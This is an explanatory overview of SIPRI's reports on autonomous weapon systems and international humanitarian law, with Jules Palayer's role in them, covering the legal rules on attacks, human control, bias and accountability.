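# Jules Palayer and SIPRI's reports on autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law

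## Jules Palayer, the SIPRI reports and the law they examine

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Such weapons have been on the agenda of United Nations talks since 2013. Much of the argument concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties fight armed conflicts and whom they may harm. Bruun, Bo and Goussac noted in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2023) that no government disputes that AWS must comply with IHL. But governments disagree about what compliance requires of the people who develop and use these weapons, and about how much of the work of complying those people may leave to a machine. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that has studied conflict, armaments and disarmament since 1966, has published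 a series of reports on these questions since 2020.

Jules Palayer is a researcher in SIPRI's Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme. According to his SIPRI staff biography (*Jules Palayer*), he works on the risks that AI poses to peace and security, on AI regulation, and on responsible innovation as a way of governing technology. His other publications include a paper with Chernavskikh on military AI and nuclear escalation, which SIPRI dates to June 2025, and *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (2025), a report with Boulanin and Ovink.

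### Who wrote what

Four of Palayer's colleagues, Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun, Netta Goussac and Marta Bo, wrote most of SIPRI's legal reports on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), in varying combinations. Palayer wrote none of them, and SIPRI's list of AWS publications, which goes back to 1987, has no title under his name.

The reports began with *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in which Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) tried to work out what control people need to have over an AWS in practice. SIPRI produced it jointly with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to protect victims of armed conflict, after a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. Several governments were by then asking for closer work on IHL, and in early 2020 SIPRI began a one-year project on it. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) presented the results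 in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) then examined accountability when someone breaks the law with an AWS, in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In March 2023 Bruun, Bo and Goussac returned to the rules of IHL and sorted them by what they permit, prohibit and require.

Dan Smith, SIPRI's director at the time, called the 2021 report "a mapping exercise" in its preface, and the description fits the 2023 report too. The 2023 report drew on papers that governments had submitted to the UN talks and on a workshop of 27 legal experts, held in Stockholm in November 2022 under the Chatham House Rule (participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it). Bruun and colleagues acknowledge that space was limited, that some smaller governments could not make a legal adviser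 available, and that everyone had to work in English. When they report that participants agreed on a point, that is useful evidence of expert opinion, but it refers only to those 27 people and does not commit any government.

Three later reports lean more towards policy, and Palayer appears in the acknowledgements of each. Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asked experts to work through invented scenarios to see what they would ban and what they would only restrict. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compared AWS with software that helps people choose or assess targets but does not itself apply force. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, interviewed government representatives and NGOs in confidence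 about where the UN talks could go next. Being acknowledged does not make Palayer responsible for the reports' conclusions, and Bruun accepts sole responsibility for the views in the 2024 report.

Palayer's writing on AWS appears in the SIPRI Yearbook, the institute's annual survey of armaments and disarmament. Palayer and Bruun covered the events of 2024 in a chapter of the 2025 edition, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. In a chapter with the same title, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) described how governments argued over AWS during 2025. The 2026 chapter is the clearest link between Palayer and the legal series. It cites the March 2023 report for the point that AWS raise new questions about what the law requires from humans and permits from machines. That point is too general to show that Palayer shares the report's reading of any particular rule.

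| Date | Short title | Authors | Palayer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | *Limits on Autonomy* | Boulanin, Davison, Goussac and Peldán Carlsson (SIPRI and the ICRC) | Not an author |
| June 2021 | *AWS and IHL* | Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac | Not an author |
| October 2022 | *Retaining Human Responsibility* | Bo, Bruun and Boulanin | Not an author |
| March 2023 | *Compliance with IHL* | Bruun, Bo and Goussac | Not an author |
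| August 2024 | *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach* | Bruun | Thanked for comments |
| June 2025 | *AWS and AI-Enabled Decision Support* | Blanchard and Bruun | Thanked for insights and support |
| September 2025 | *Towards Multilateral Policy* | Blanchard and Goussac | Thanked for insights and support |
| 2025 | Yearbook chapter 12 | Palayer and Bruun | Co-author |
| 2026 | Yearbook chapter 14 | Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin | Co-author |

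Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, rather than Palayer, wrote a more recent SIPRI essay, *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (26 November 2026). It discusses the danger that companies gain undue influence over the rules for military AI.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Governments have never agreed on a definition of AWS, so the SIPRI authors use their own. Their 2023 version defines an AWS as a weapon that can identify and select a target and then use force against it, whether lethal or not, with no human stepping in. The UN talks use a narrower term, lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they leave out "lethal" because whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and a weapon that injures people without killing them still does harm.

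This definition depends on which tasks the machine performs, not on how autonomous it is overall. A drone that flies and navigates by itself but fires only at a target a person has picked is not an AWS. An AWS also doesn't have to contain any AI. Blanchard and Bruun point out that some people class landmines as AWS, although the policy debate is mainly about machine learning that could let a weapon operate in open, changing surroundings and attack individual people.

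Bruun and colleagues describe three traits that set AWS apart. An AWS works from target profiles, which are preprogrammed sets of signs that its sensors and software can recognise. Its surroundings, as well as the user's input, trigger the use of force, so people can make parts of that decision earlier than with a traditional weapon. By default, the weapon needs no human input to identify, select or apply force to a target, though an operator may still watch and may keep the power to override it.

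Together, these traits mean that the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or where and when. Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. (Bruun's 2024 scenarios use two imaginary ones, one for use against armoured vehicles and one for use against people.) The commander sends the anti-armour kind over a valley for two hours with a profile that matches tanks. The commander has chosen a type of target, an area and a period, but which tank the weapon hits, where and when, depends on what comes within range of its sensors. By then the tank may be alone in a field or parked in a village street. The commander therefore has to rely on assumptions about what the valley will look like later. A gunner who fires at a tank in plain sight has to assume far less, because the strike comes seconds after the decision.

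The reports differ slightly on how large this gap is. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that users do not know the specific target, time or place when they activate the weapon. The 2021 and 2023 reports say only that users will not *necessarily* know them. The later wording seems better, because a user may have a very good idea of what the weapon will hit if it searches a small stretch of empty sea for five minutes, but very little idea if it searches a populated valley for a day. The same traits also give armed forces a reason to want AWS. The 2021 report notes that such weapons can react faster than a person and keep working where the enemy has cut communications.

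### The four rules on attacks

The SIPRI reports focus on four rules for the conduct of hostilities. States wrote these rules into Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC also counts them as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. The duties fall on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack. The reports call these people, including commanders, the users of an AWS.

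All four rules concern "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against an adversary, in offence or in defence. It is fairly clear when an attack with a rifle happens, but less clear with an AWS. On one view, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects somebody or something. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues took it to begin at activation, because from then on anyone in the area who fits the target profile is in direct danger. The choice matters because it determines the period in which the user has to meet the duties that follow.

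Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict must always tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A person's protection can change. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack, and a soldier who surrenders, or is out of action because of wounds or sickness, gains it. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian. The status of objects can change too. A military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. A house can meet that test while enemy troops occupy it and fail it once they leave. In the valley, then, a profile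 that picks out tanks and ignores tractors is not enough, because a tank whose crew is trying to surrender looks much the same to a sensor as one that is still fighting.

The prohibition on indiscriminate attacks covers attacks that are liable to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as IHL requires. Bruun and colleagues therefore read the rule as covering both weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and careless uses of weapons that a more careful user could have aimed. The loitering munition might comply with the rule over an empty desert but violate it over a town. It is harder to decide, for any AWS, whether "all tanks in this valley" counts as a specific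 military objective, and experts are divided.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect the incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military gain expected from the attack. The rule therefore permits some civilian harm. It judges the attack by what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the outcome alone neither proves a violation nor excuses a reckless attack. The law gives no formula for weighing a destroyed tank against a civilian life, so someone must judge each case. The commander in the example must do so without knowing who will be standing near the tank.

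The rule on precautions in attack is the most practical of the four. It obliges the parties to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, as far as is feasible. If they expect the harm to be excessive, they must not launch the attack. Even after launch, an attack must be called off or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection under the law, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This last duty is difficult to apply to a weapon that may strike two hours after activation, because someone has to be in a position to notice that things have changed and to act on it.

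### The treaty and the expert group

Most of the intergovernmental argument over these rules takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the CCW Convention) of 1981. Blanchard and Goussac describe it as a framework treaty. Its separate protocols apply two general rules of IHL to particular weapons. These rules ban indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The member states held informal expert meetings on LAWS from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has led the work since 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to all member states, and other states, international organisations and NGOs may attend. It works by consensus,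 so a few governments can delay progress. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the outcome would be legally binding.

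## What humanitarian law permits, prohibits and requires of autonomous weapons

In their March 2023 report, Bruun and colleagues asked what IHL permits people to leave to an AWS, which weapons and uses it prohibits, and what it requires users to know and do. Readers can check the government papers they drew on to see which government holds which view. They report the views from their Stockholm workshop anonymously, in phrases such as "at least a handful", so it is hard to tell how much support an argument had. The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office funded the project, and Bruun and colleagues describe the UK's legal position alongside competing ones without endorsing it.

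### How far people may rely on the machine

Governments seem to agree that no treaty or customary rule prohibits people from using autonomous functions to inform, support and partly carry out the judgements that IHL requires of them. A commander could let software match a radar signal to a known type of enemy air defence. They also seem to agree that this reliance has limits, but not on what those limits are. Workshop participants gave four reasons for a limit, some of which apply much more broadly than others.

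Some rules assign duties explicitly to people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I puts the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it doesn't specify how much they may rely on a machine or how close to the strike they must make their judgements. A commander who sets a target profile and launches the weapon an hour before it strikes has still planned and decided on an attack. Any argument from Article 57 also depends on the protocol's wording. The ICRC's statement of the matching customary rule, which matters most for states outside the protocol such as the United States, doesn't specify who must take precautions.

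Participants also argued that a machine cannot answer for a violation. One said, "The law does not bite on machines". If no human decision led to a strike, it may be impossible to hold a state or a person responsible for it. This is a good reason to keep a person responsible, but a government could do that by making the commander who activates the weapon answerable for whatever follows. The argument doesn't show how closely that commander has to supervise the weapon.

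Several states and the ICRC make a broader argument from judgement. They hold that key rules require an assessment of the particular situation, which nobody can reduce to numbers or sensor readings. Participants' examples included deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting, whether civilian harm would be excessive, and whether destroying an object would bring a definite military advantage. They paid particular attention to the duty to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Most accepted that programmers might be able to write "doubt" into an AWS, but only as a fail-safe in addition to a person's judgement. If this argument is right, people must also make these judgements reasonably close to the attack, because the judgements become outdated.

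The United States and the United Kingdom read the same rules differently and see nothing in them that prohibits heavy reliance on machines, provided that decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. In their view, people can exercise judgement well before the strike if the technology and circumstances allow it. A few states and experts add that software could lawfully calculate elements of the proportionality assessment and help commanders by finding gaps in their information. Several participants pointed out that someone would then have to assign numerical values to the factors commanders must legally weigh. Those who think judgement can come early still need to explain how early. The argument for human judgement seems strongest for proportionality. It is weaker for recognising a warship at sea, where a human officer may also have little more than a sensor reading to go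 on.

The remaining reason is the Martens Clause, a provision of the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I under which "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" continue to protect people where no specific rule does. Several states and the ICRC argue that unlimited reliance on machines would violate those principles. Better sensors would not remove this objection, because even a perfectly accurate weapon could offend public conscience. But the workshop participants did not agree on what the clause means for AWS. Even the ICRC left the clause outside the scope of its December 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues*, and argued from distinction, proportionality and precautions.

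Much of this depends on a disagreement that Boulanin and colleagues identified in 2021. Some people think IHL lets armed forces combine humans and machines however they like as long as the effects are lawful. Others think it also requires humans to make certain evaluations themselves. On the first view, most of today's limits are technical and will loosen as the weapons improve, whereas on the second they will stay regardless. Bruun and colleagues found participants divided on the same point, and asked governments to specify which of their limits come from legal principle and which from the current state of technology.

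### Two disputes over what the law prohibits

States broadly agree that using an AWS is unlawful if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or keep its effects within the limits that IHL sets. They disagree about how to apply that test, including what "specific" means.

Lawyers have traditionally taken "a specific military objective" to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified as a lawful target. The legal commentaries do not explain how specific the objective must be. The traditional meaning fits an AWS badly because the system's target profile usually describes a type of target. Some participants therefore argued that the phrase can cover a class of objectives, so that an AWS may strike any tank of the class in its profile. The experts agreed that an objective is narrower than a "goal" or a "mission", but agreed on little else about its meaning.

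Others cited Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I, under which a bombardment is indiscriminate if it treats clearly separate military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. They took this to mean that an AWS that attacks several distinct targets in one mission could be unlawful. The rule supports them well if the weapon is over a village, but much less if it is over open desert, because it covers only places where civilians are concentrated. A strict one-target rule would also seem to cast doubt on weapons that armed forces already use, such as ship defences that fire at any incoming missiles their sensors detect. A weakness of the class reading is that it sets no obvious limit on how broad a class can be, so a class could be one model of tank or all vehicles.

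Partly for this reason, many experts consider the type of target as well as the number. A majority at the workshop thought that AWS raise fewer problems when they attack objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, than objects that are military only by their use, location or purpose. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then carries civilians again. A target profile that was correct when the bus carried soldiers could later match a protected object. According to the ICRC's position paper, armed forces today typically use AWS only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. This practice has largely avoided the hardest cases, although the ICRC sees a recent trend towards looser constraints.

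The other dispute is whether unpredictability can itself be a ground for prohibition. Bruun and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A weapon is technically unpredictable if it may not perform as it did in testing. It is unpredictable for the user if the user cannot foresee its likely effects, which depend on the surroundings and the mission as well as the machine. Participants agreed that IHL prohibits a "predictably unpredictable" AWS, such as one that "targets everything that moves". But that example does little to settle the dispute, because nobody can direct such a weapon at a military objective, so the existing test already prohibits it.

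At least a few participants considered weapons that go on learning after activation indiscriminate by nature, however carefully people use them, because the weapon in the field is no longer the one that was tested. The ICRC argues more cautiously that opaque systems, such as those that change how they function after activation, leave users without control over the effects and are "potentially" indiscriminate by nature. It also wants a new treaty to ban unpredictable AWS.

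A few experts at the workshop replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable, as long as the developers had tested and reviewed that ability beforehand. Others thought that the acceptable amount of unpredictability depends on where and how people use the weapon. The United States accepts some uncertainty about when and where an AWS will strike, provided that it strikes only targets that fit its profile and are inside a set area. Bruun and colleagues suggest that the greatest obstacle to using unpredictability as a test may be that IHL contains no standard of predictability, which makes it hard to call a weapon unlawful on this ground alone. Several experts thought that the ban on indiscriminate *use* already addresses most of the concern about unpredictable weapons.

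### What users must know, and when

The rules on attacks imply that users must be able to reasonably foresee and limit what an AWS does. Workshop participants listed six things that a user should know:

- which people or objects the weapon could strike in its area and period of operation
- what influences whether and when it strikes
- what in the surroundings could affect how it works
- how and when the user can interact with it
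- the facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful
- the risk of malfunction, error and misidentification

Several participants thought that also requiring users to have deep technical knowledge of the programming was neither legally nor practically feasible. The report argues that users still need some, and suggests that the amount could depend on the software, because a user who relies on an algorithm that recommends actions has more need to understand it than one whose algorithm only describes what has happened.

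IHL is less clear about how sure the user has to be. It does not demand certainty, and commanders may act in good faith on the information reasonably available to them. Some states and experts have proposed that AWS users be "reasonably certain" or "sufficiently certain" of the effects, or have "sufficient assurance" of them, but none of these phrases has an agreed meaning. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I seems stricter, since it requires commanders to seek more information if they have even slight doubt about a target. Lawyers have had similar arguments about explosive weapons in towns, but those concerned a strike's knock-on effects, such as the effects of cutting off a water supply, whereas the user of an AWS may be unsure about the strike itself.

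The standard for what users must know matters because states and experts seem to agree that an unintended strike is not a violation if the party took due care and nobody intended or foresaw the malfunction or mistake that caused it. A standard that requires users to know less could let parties excuse more civilian deaths as accidents.

Governments are also divided over how far in advance users can do all this. Some infer from the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that a person must be involved while the weapon applies force. Others, including Germany, reply that precautions do not necessarily require human intervention. Germany holds that users may rely on sufficient assurance that the weapon will act foreseeably and within the law, and that a weapon may deactivate itself if necessary.

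There is disagreement over when an attack begins. According to Bruun and colleagues, the latest point at which it could arguably begin is when the weapon applies force. The United States has argued that activating a weapon might not be an attack, while some participants argued that "every shot is an attack". Each new attack requires a new legal assessment, so under the every-shot view a weapon that fires three times needs three assessments. The duty of constant care applies throughout military operations, not only during attacks. Some participants therefore thought that precautions must start at the design stage, with developers building weapons that users can still call off. Others thought that commanders should consider such fail-safes when choosing a weapon, but that an AWS without them could be lawful in limited circumstances.

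### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a loitering munition over a fixed area of farmland for one hour. Its target profile matches one class of armoured vehicle. Surveillance that morning showed several of these vehicles and no civilians, but an open public road crosses the area. Forty minutes after launch, the munition detects one of the vehicles by the roadside just as a bus stops beside it.

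| Question | More permissive reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Is the class of vehicles a specific military objective? | Yes. Any vehicle in the class will do. | No. The commander needed one particular vehicle in mind. |
| May the commander launch without knowing where and when the munition will strike? | Yes, if it strikes only this class of vehicle, inside the area. | No. The commander must foresee the place and time too. |
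| Must a person be able to stop the strike when the bus arrives? | Not necessarily, if the commander had sufficient assurance at launch that the munition would act lawfully. | Yes. Someone must be watching and able to intervene. |
| When must someone assess the danger to civilians? | Before launch, for the whole hour. | Again, close to the moment of the strike. |

Even if the law is read permissively on every point, the commander had to consider before launch whether the harm to people on the road might be excessive, because the road was open and the commander could have foreseen traffic. The ICRC's position paper sets a demanding version of this test, under which users must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole time the weapon is active. The commander would probably fail that test here, but might pass by closing the road or cutting the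 weapon's active time from an hour to ten minutes.

If the same munition were used over an empty salt flat with no road, the lawyers who worried about the bus would have much less reason to object, because very little can change there in an hour. Those who insist on one particular vehicle would still object, because they object to the target profile itself, regardless of the danger. If the munition also adjusted its own recognition software in flight, the experts who consider weapons that do this indiscriminate by nature would call it unlawful even there.

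### Testing the rules on scenarios

Bruun and colleagues describe a "context dependency problem": governments and experts answered many of their questions by saying that it depends on the circumstances. That is often true, but it lets governments and experts agree in general terms without finding out whether they would approve the same attack. Bruun and colleagues' main recommendation is that states work through concrete scenarios, varying the weapon, the type of target, the presence of civilians, and whether the operation is offensive or defensive. States could use these scenarios to identify designs and uses that IHL already prohibits, spell out what each person involved has to know and do, and find limits they want for ethical, political or military reasons even where the law doesn't require them. Bruun applied this method in a 2024 report, and Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) compiled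 43 scenarios for the UN's disarmament research institute in their *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The recommendation is sensible, but scenarios probably can't settle every disagreement. They help when people disagree about facts, such as how likely a bus is to appear. A lawyer who thinks IHL concerns only effects and one who thinks it requires human judgement will still disagree about the law in every scenario. Working through the scenarios would at least show how often that disagreement changes the answer.

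### Bias in military AI

Bruun and Bo used hypothetical cases themselves in SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published in August 2025 with German government funding. They interviewed five experts and invited 15 to a workshop in Stockholm that February. SIPRI lists the ICRC, governments, OpenAI and Palantir (a software company that works for armed forces) among those represented. Bruun and Bo use "bias" to mean that a system unintentionally favours or disfavours certain people in a systemic and unfair way. It can come from social inequalities, developers' choices or changes during a war. For example, the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict, so older data may no longer describe the population accurately.

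Bruun and Bo write that a biased AWS may mistake protected people or objects for targets, which threatens compliance with the principle of distinction. If its training data link groups of armed young men with the enemy, it may pick out men who are hunting or firing guns at a celebration. One workshop case involved an anti-personnel loitering munition that held fire when it detected arms above the head. Participants objected that people surrender in different ways in different cultures. They broadly agreed that it would be unlawful to use an AWS against people if it had not been designed to account for those differences, and some doubted that anti-personnel AWS should be used at all.

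The system may also fail to detect civilians who are present, which threatens compliance with proportionality. Here the report concentrates on AI-enabled decision support systems, because experts widely consider it legally and technically unfeasible to delegate proportionality assessments to an AWS. Software that uses phone activity as a sign of civilian presence may overlook people who have no phones. This could also affect the attack with the munition over the farmland. The munition's target profile describes a vehicle, so demographic bias is less likely to make it misidentify the target. But if the commander relied on phone data before launch, they could wrongly conclude that the fields were empty.

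Whether a biased result violates IHL depends largely on whether the people responsible could or should have foreseen the bias. Bruun and Bo (2025) stress in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that the rule on precautions is central here. A party can breach that rule through negligence. In the longer report, they say that feasible precautions arguably include care during design, such as using representative training data, a point disputed at the 2022 workshop. Experts also disagreed again about target profiles. Some thought that very general profiles conflict with the individual assessments that distinction requires, while others thought that IHL leaves parties broad discretion in writing them.

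IHL also prohibits "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The rule clearly protects prisoners and others in a party's power, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers targeting. If it does, using a system that regularly failed to detect members of a minority could breach both this rule and the rule on proportionality. Bruun and Bo leave that question to states. They do not think developers can remove bias entirely. Most of the experts they consulted favoured keeping AI-enabled AWS out of populated areas and using them only against objects that are military by nature. Better local data would help, but to get it armed forces might have to put the civilians they are trying to protect under closer surveillance.

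## Human control and accountability for violations

A commander who can't know exactly what an AWS will strike needs other ways to keep its effects within the law. Boulanin and colleagues concluded in 2020 that users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and must exercise their own judgement and intent over the use of force. They proposed controls on the weapon, its surroundings, and how people interact with it.

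The experts at their 2019 workshop disagreed about whether better technology could one day make such controls unnecessary, but both sides accepted all three kinds as a minimum.

### Three kinds of control

Limits on the weapon cover the types of target it may attack, the area it may search, how long it stays active and how powerful its munitions are. Designers can also add a fail-safe that makes the weapon switch off, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its area. These limits mainly help with distinction, and they work best for targets that are military by nature, such as warships. A bridge can stop being a military objective when enemy troops no longer use it, but it would still match the weapon's target profile. Boulanin and colleagues therefore doubted that such limits alone could ensure compliance in most combat.

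Many governments and NGOs object on ethical grounds to weapons that select people as targets, because such weapons reduce a human life to data points and remove a soldier's chance to show mercy when the law would allow a shot. Programming the weapon to recognise a white flag would not restore that discretion. A rule against targeting people would address much of the objection, but not all of it, because attacks on tanks and aircraft can still kill their crews.

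Control over the surroundings means using an AWS only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings. It makes the commander's assumptions at launch more likely to hold until the strike, and it addresses the ethical concern about danger to bystanders. Because nobody can supervise a landmine, armies relied on fences and warning signs, but these did not protect civilians well enough, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. Barriers are also hard to maintain in towns or where the enemy can interfere. Even an area without civilians may contain soldiers trying to surrender.

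Human supervision helps meet the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, because someone can notice a change in circumstances and stop it. It also keeps a person morally involved in the decision. Boulanin and colleagues thought supervision necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings, and probably in every use of an AWS against people. But supervision requires time, which a ship under missile attack may not have, and a communication link, which an enemy may jam.

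People are also bad at supervising machines. The more reliable a system seems, the less closely its operators tend to watch it. Operators who distrust a system may ignore sound information, which is how Boulanin and colleagues explain the USS *Vincennes* shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Others can't work out what is happening quickly enough when they suddenly have to take over. According to the report, this problem led to two incidents in 2003 in which US Patriot air defence systems hit friendly forces. The Patriot commander described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Supervisors may also come to feel that the machine is responsible for what happens, an effect researchers call a "moral buffer".

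More staff can help. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run robots safely:

N(humans) = N(vehicles) + N(payloads) + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. One vehicle with one payload would need three people, and ten such vehicles would need 21. This is only a rule of thumb, but it suggests that armed forces that rely on close supervision can't expect AWS to save much labour.

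Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of control, and tightening some where others are weak, because each kind can fail. The munition over the farmland already had limits on its target type, area and active time. Closing the road would have added control over the surroundings, and an operator with a video link and an abort button would have added supervision. Without either, the commander relied almost entirely on the morning's surveillance.

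### Who must do what, and when

In the 2021 report, Boulanin and colleagues concluded that lawful use of an AWS depends on people being able to foresee its effects, keep its operation within the rules on attacks, and trace what it did back to the people responsible. They found no general answer in IHL to how much human–machine interaction these conditions require. Instead, they suggested breaking the problem down by asking who must do what, when and where. Governments have since argued about traceability in the UN talks.

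| Dimension | Key legal questions |
|---|---|
| Who | Does responsibility for using an AWS rest with one person or several? If several, how do their contributions combine? What may the people exposed to an attack demand? |
| What | Does IHL require, allow or forbid people to entrust legal value judgements, partly or fully, to a machine? |
| When | How long before a strike may people make these judgements? How long may an AWS operate before someone must suspend or stop it? |
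| Where | How far from the scene may people make these judgements? Where may an AWS travel, and how do its surroundings affect what is lawful? |
| All four | How should people assess unpredictability before use, control it during use and investigate it afterwards? |

Developers choose an autonomous weapon's sensors and decide whether anyone will be able to call off an attack. Lawyers review the weapon before the armed forces adopt it, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires of states that have joined the protocol. Planners then set the area and duration of the attack, a commander decides to launch it, and an operator may watch. The 2020 report recommended working backwards from the attack. If an attack over farmland with an open road would be lawful only if someone can stop the strike, the developers must provide a way to stop it and the army must train somebody to use it. Careful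 design cannot replace the commander's judgement about a particular attack.

The 2021 report left most of these questions to governments, along with the underlying dispute over whether IHL regulates only effects or also requires human judgement. If human judgement matters in itself, the same reasoning could apply to military software that is not a weapon.

### When a person makes the final decision

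Blanchard and Bruun examined that kind of software in June 2025. They divide military targeting into setting goals, finding targets and choosing how to attack them, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. An AWS operates only during the attack, while AI-enabled decision support systems can contribute much more widely. Such a system might suggest a person as a target because their daily movements resemble those of suspected fighters. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target has reached a particular place.

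An AWS that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system harms the civilian only if somebody acts on it. This human step may be a weak safeguard, because the person may exercise little judgement. The software has already influenced which targets they see and which seem urgent. Armed forces use these systems partly because they process more data than people can, so the user may be unable to check the result. Users also tend to trust automated advice too much. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a user may become "a passive approver" of whatever the system recommends.

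Boulanin and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2020 about weapons that offer a list of targets or ask for approval before firing. They regarded these as remote-controlled only if the user properly considers each target. If the user merely rubber-stamps the machine's choice, they wrote, the weapon could effectively be an AWS "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. An approval button is therefore weak evidence of human control. Better evidence would be how long the operator had to decide, what else they could check, and how often they refused.

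The same equipment can be both a decision support system and an autonomous weapon system (AWS). In manual mode, a Patriot operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, whereas in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently. Blanchard and Bruun therefore suggest looking at how people configure and use a system as well as what it can do. They think governments could reasonably add decision support systems to the existing talks on AWS, create a separate process for them, or take no specific approach to them.

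### State responsibility

In October 2022, Bo and colleagues published a report on who is accountable when someone violates international humanitarian law with an AWS. The UN expert group had mostly discussed what people must do before a violation occurs. The report draws on an online workshop and interviews with legal scholars and government representatives, and covers two legal frameworks that can both apply to the same strike.

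A state is responsible for an act or omission if it breached one of the state's international obligations and was legally the state's own conduct. These conditions come from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not binding, but lawyers widely regard them as reflecting customary law. They do not require proof of fault or damage, although the rule that the state broke may. A responsible state must stop any continuing violation and make full reparation for any injury.

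A state's obligations include the rules on attacks and supporting duties, such as training soldiers and providing legal advisers. A state could therefore be responsible for a failure that happened years before a strike. But other states rarely pursue a breach of a supporting duty on its own, because it seldom injures them directly. They may not even discover the breach, since governments do not have to publish their weapon reviews.

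Soldiers' conduct counts as the state's own, but a private software developer's normally does not unless the state instructs, directs or controls the developer, or later adopts the conduct. Even if the developer's conduct does not count as the state's, the state could be responsible for failing to review the weapon properly or to take reasonable steps to prevent violations. A state that supplies an AWS to another, knowing that the recipient will use it unlawfully, may also be responsible, though lawyers disagree about whether it must have intended to help with the violation.

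### Individual criminal responsibility

Criminal responsibility is narrower because it covers only war crimes, which are serious violations of IHL, and requires proof of both the accused person's conduct and state of mind. A person may be guilty of committing a war crime, ordering it or contributing to it, and a commander may be guilty of failing to prevent it. According to Bo and colleagues, a court could convict someone who developed or used an AWS intending to attack protected people or knowing that it would cause excessive civilian harm.

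It is much less clear whether recklessness is enough, which means knowingly taking a serious risk with civilian lives without intending to harm anyone. There is no agreed international definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and failing to take required precautions is not in itself a crime under international law. A commander could therefore violate IHL, and make their state responsible, without being guilty of a war crime.

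### Why violations may be hard to prove

Nobody can prove a breach without knowing what the law required. Bo and colleagues ask whether an AWS that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate, and whether lawyers should compare that rate with human performance. IHL sets no acceptable failure rate. Some experts would judge users by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, but others dispute that standard. Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban on making civilians the object of attack covers only deliberate attacks.

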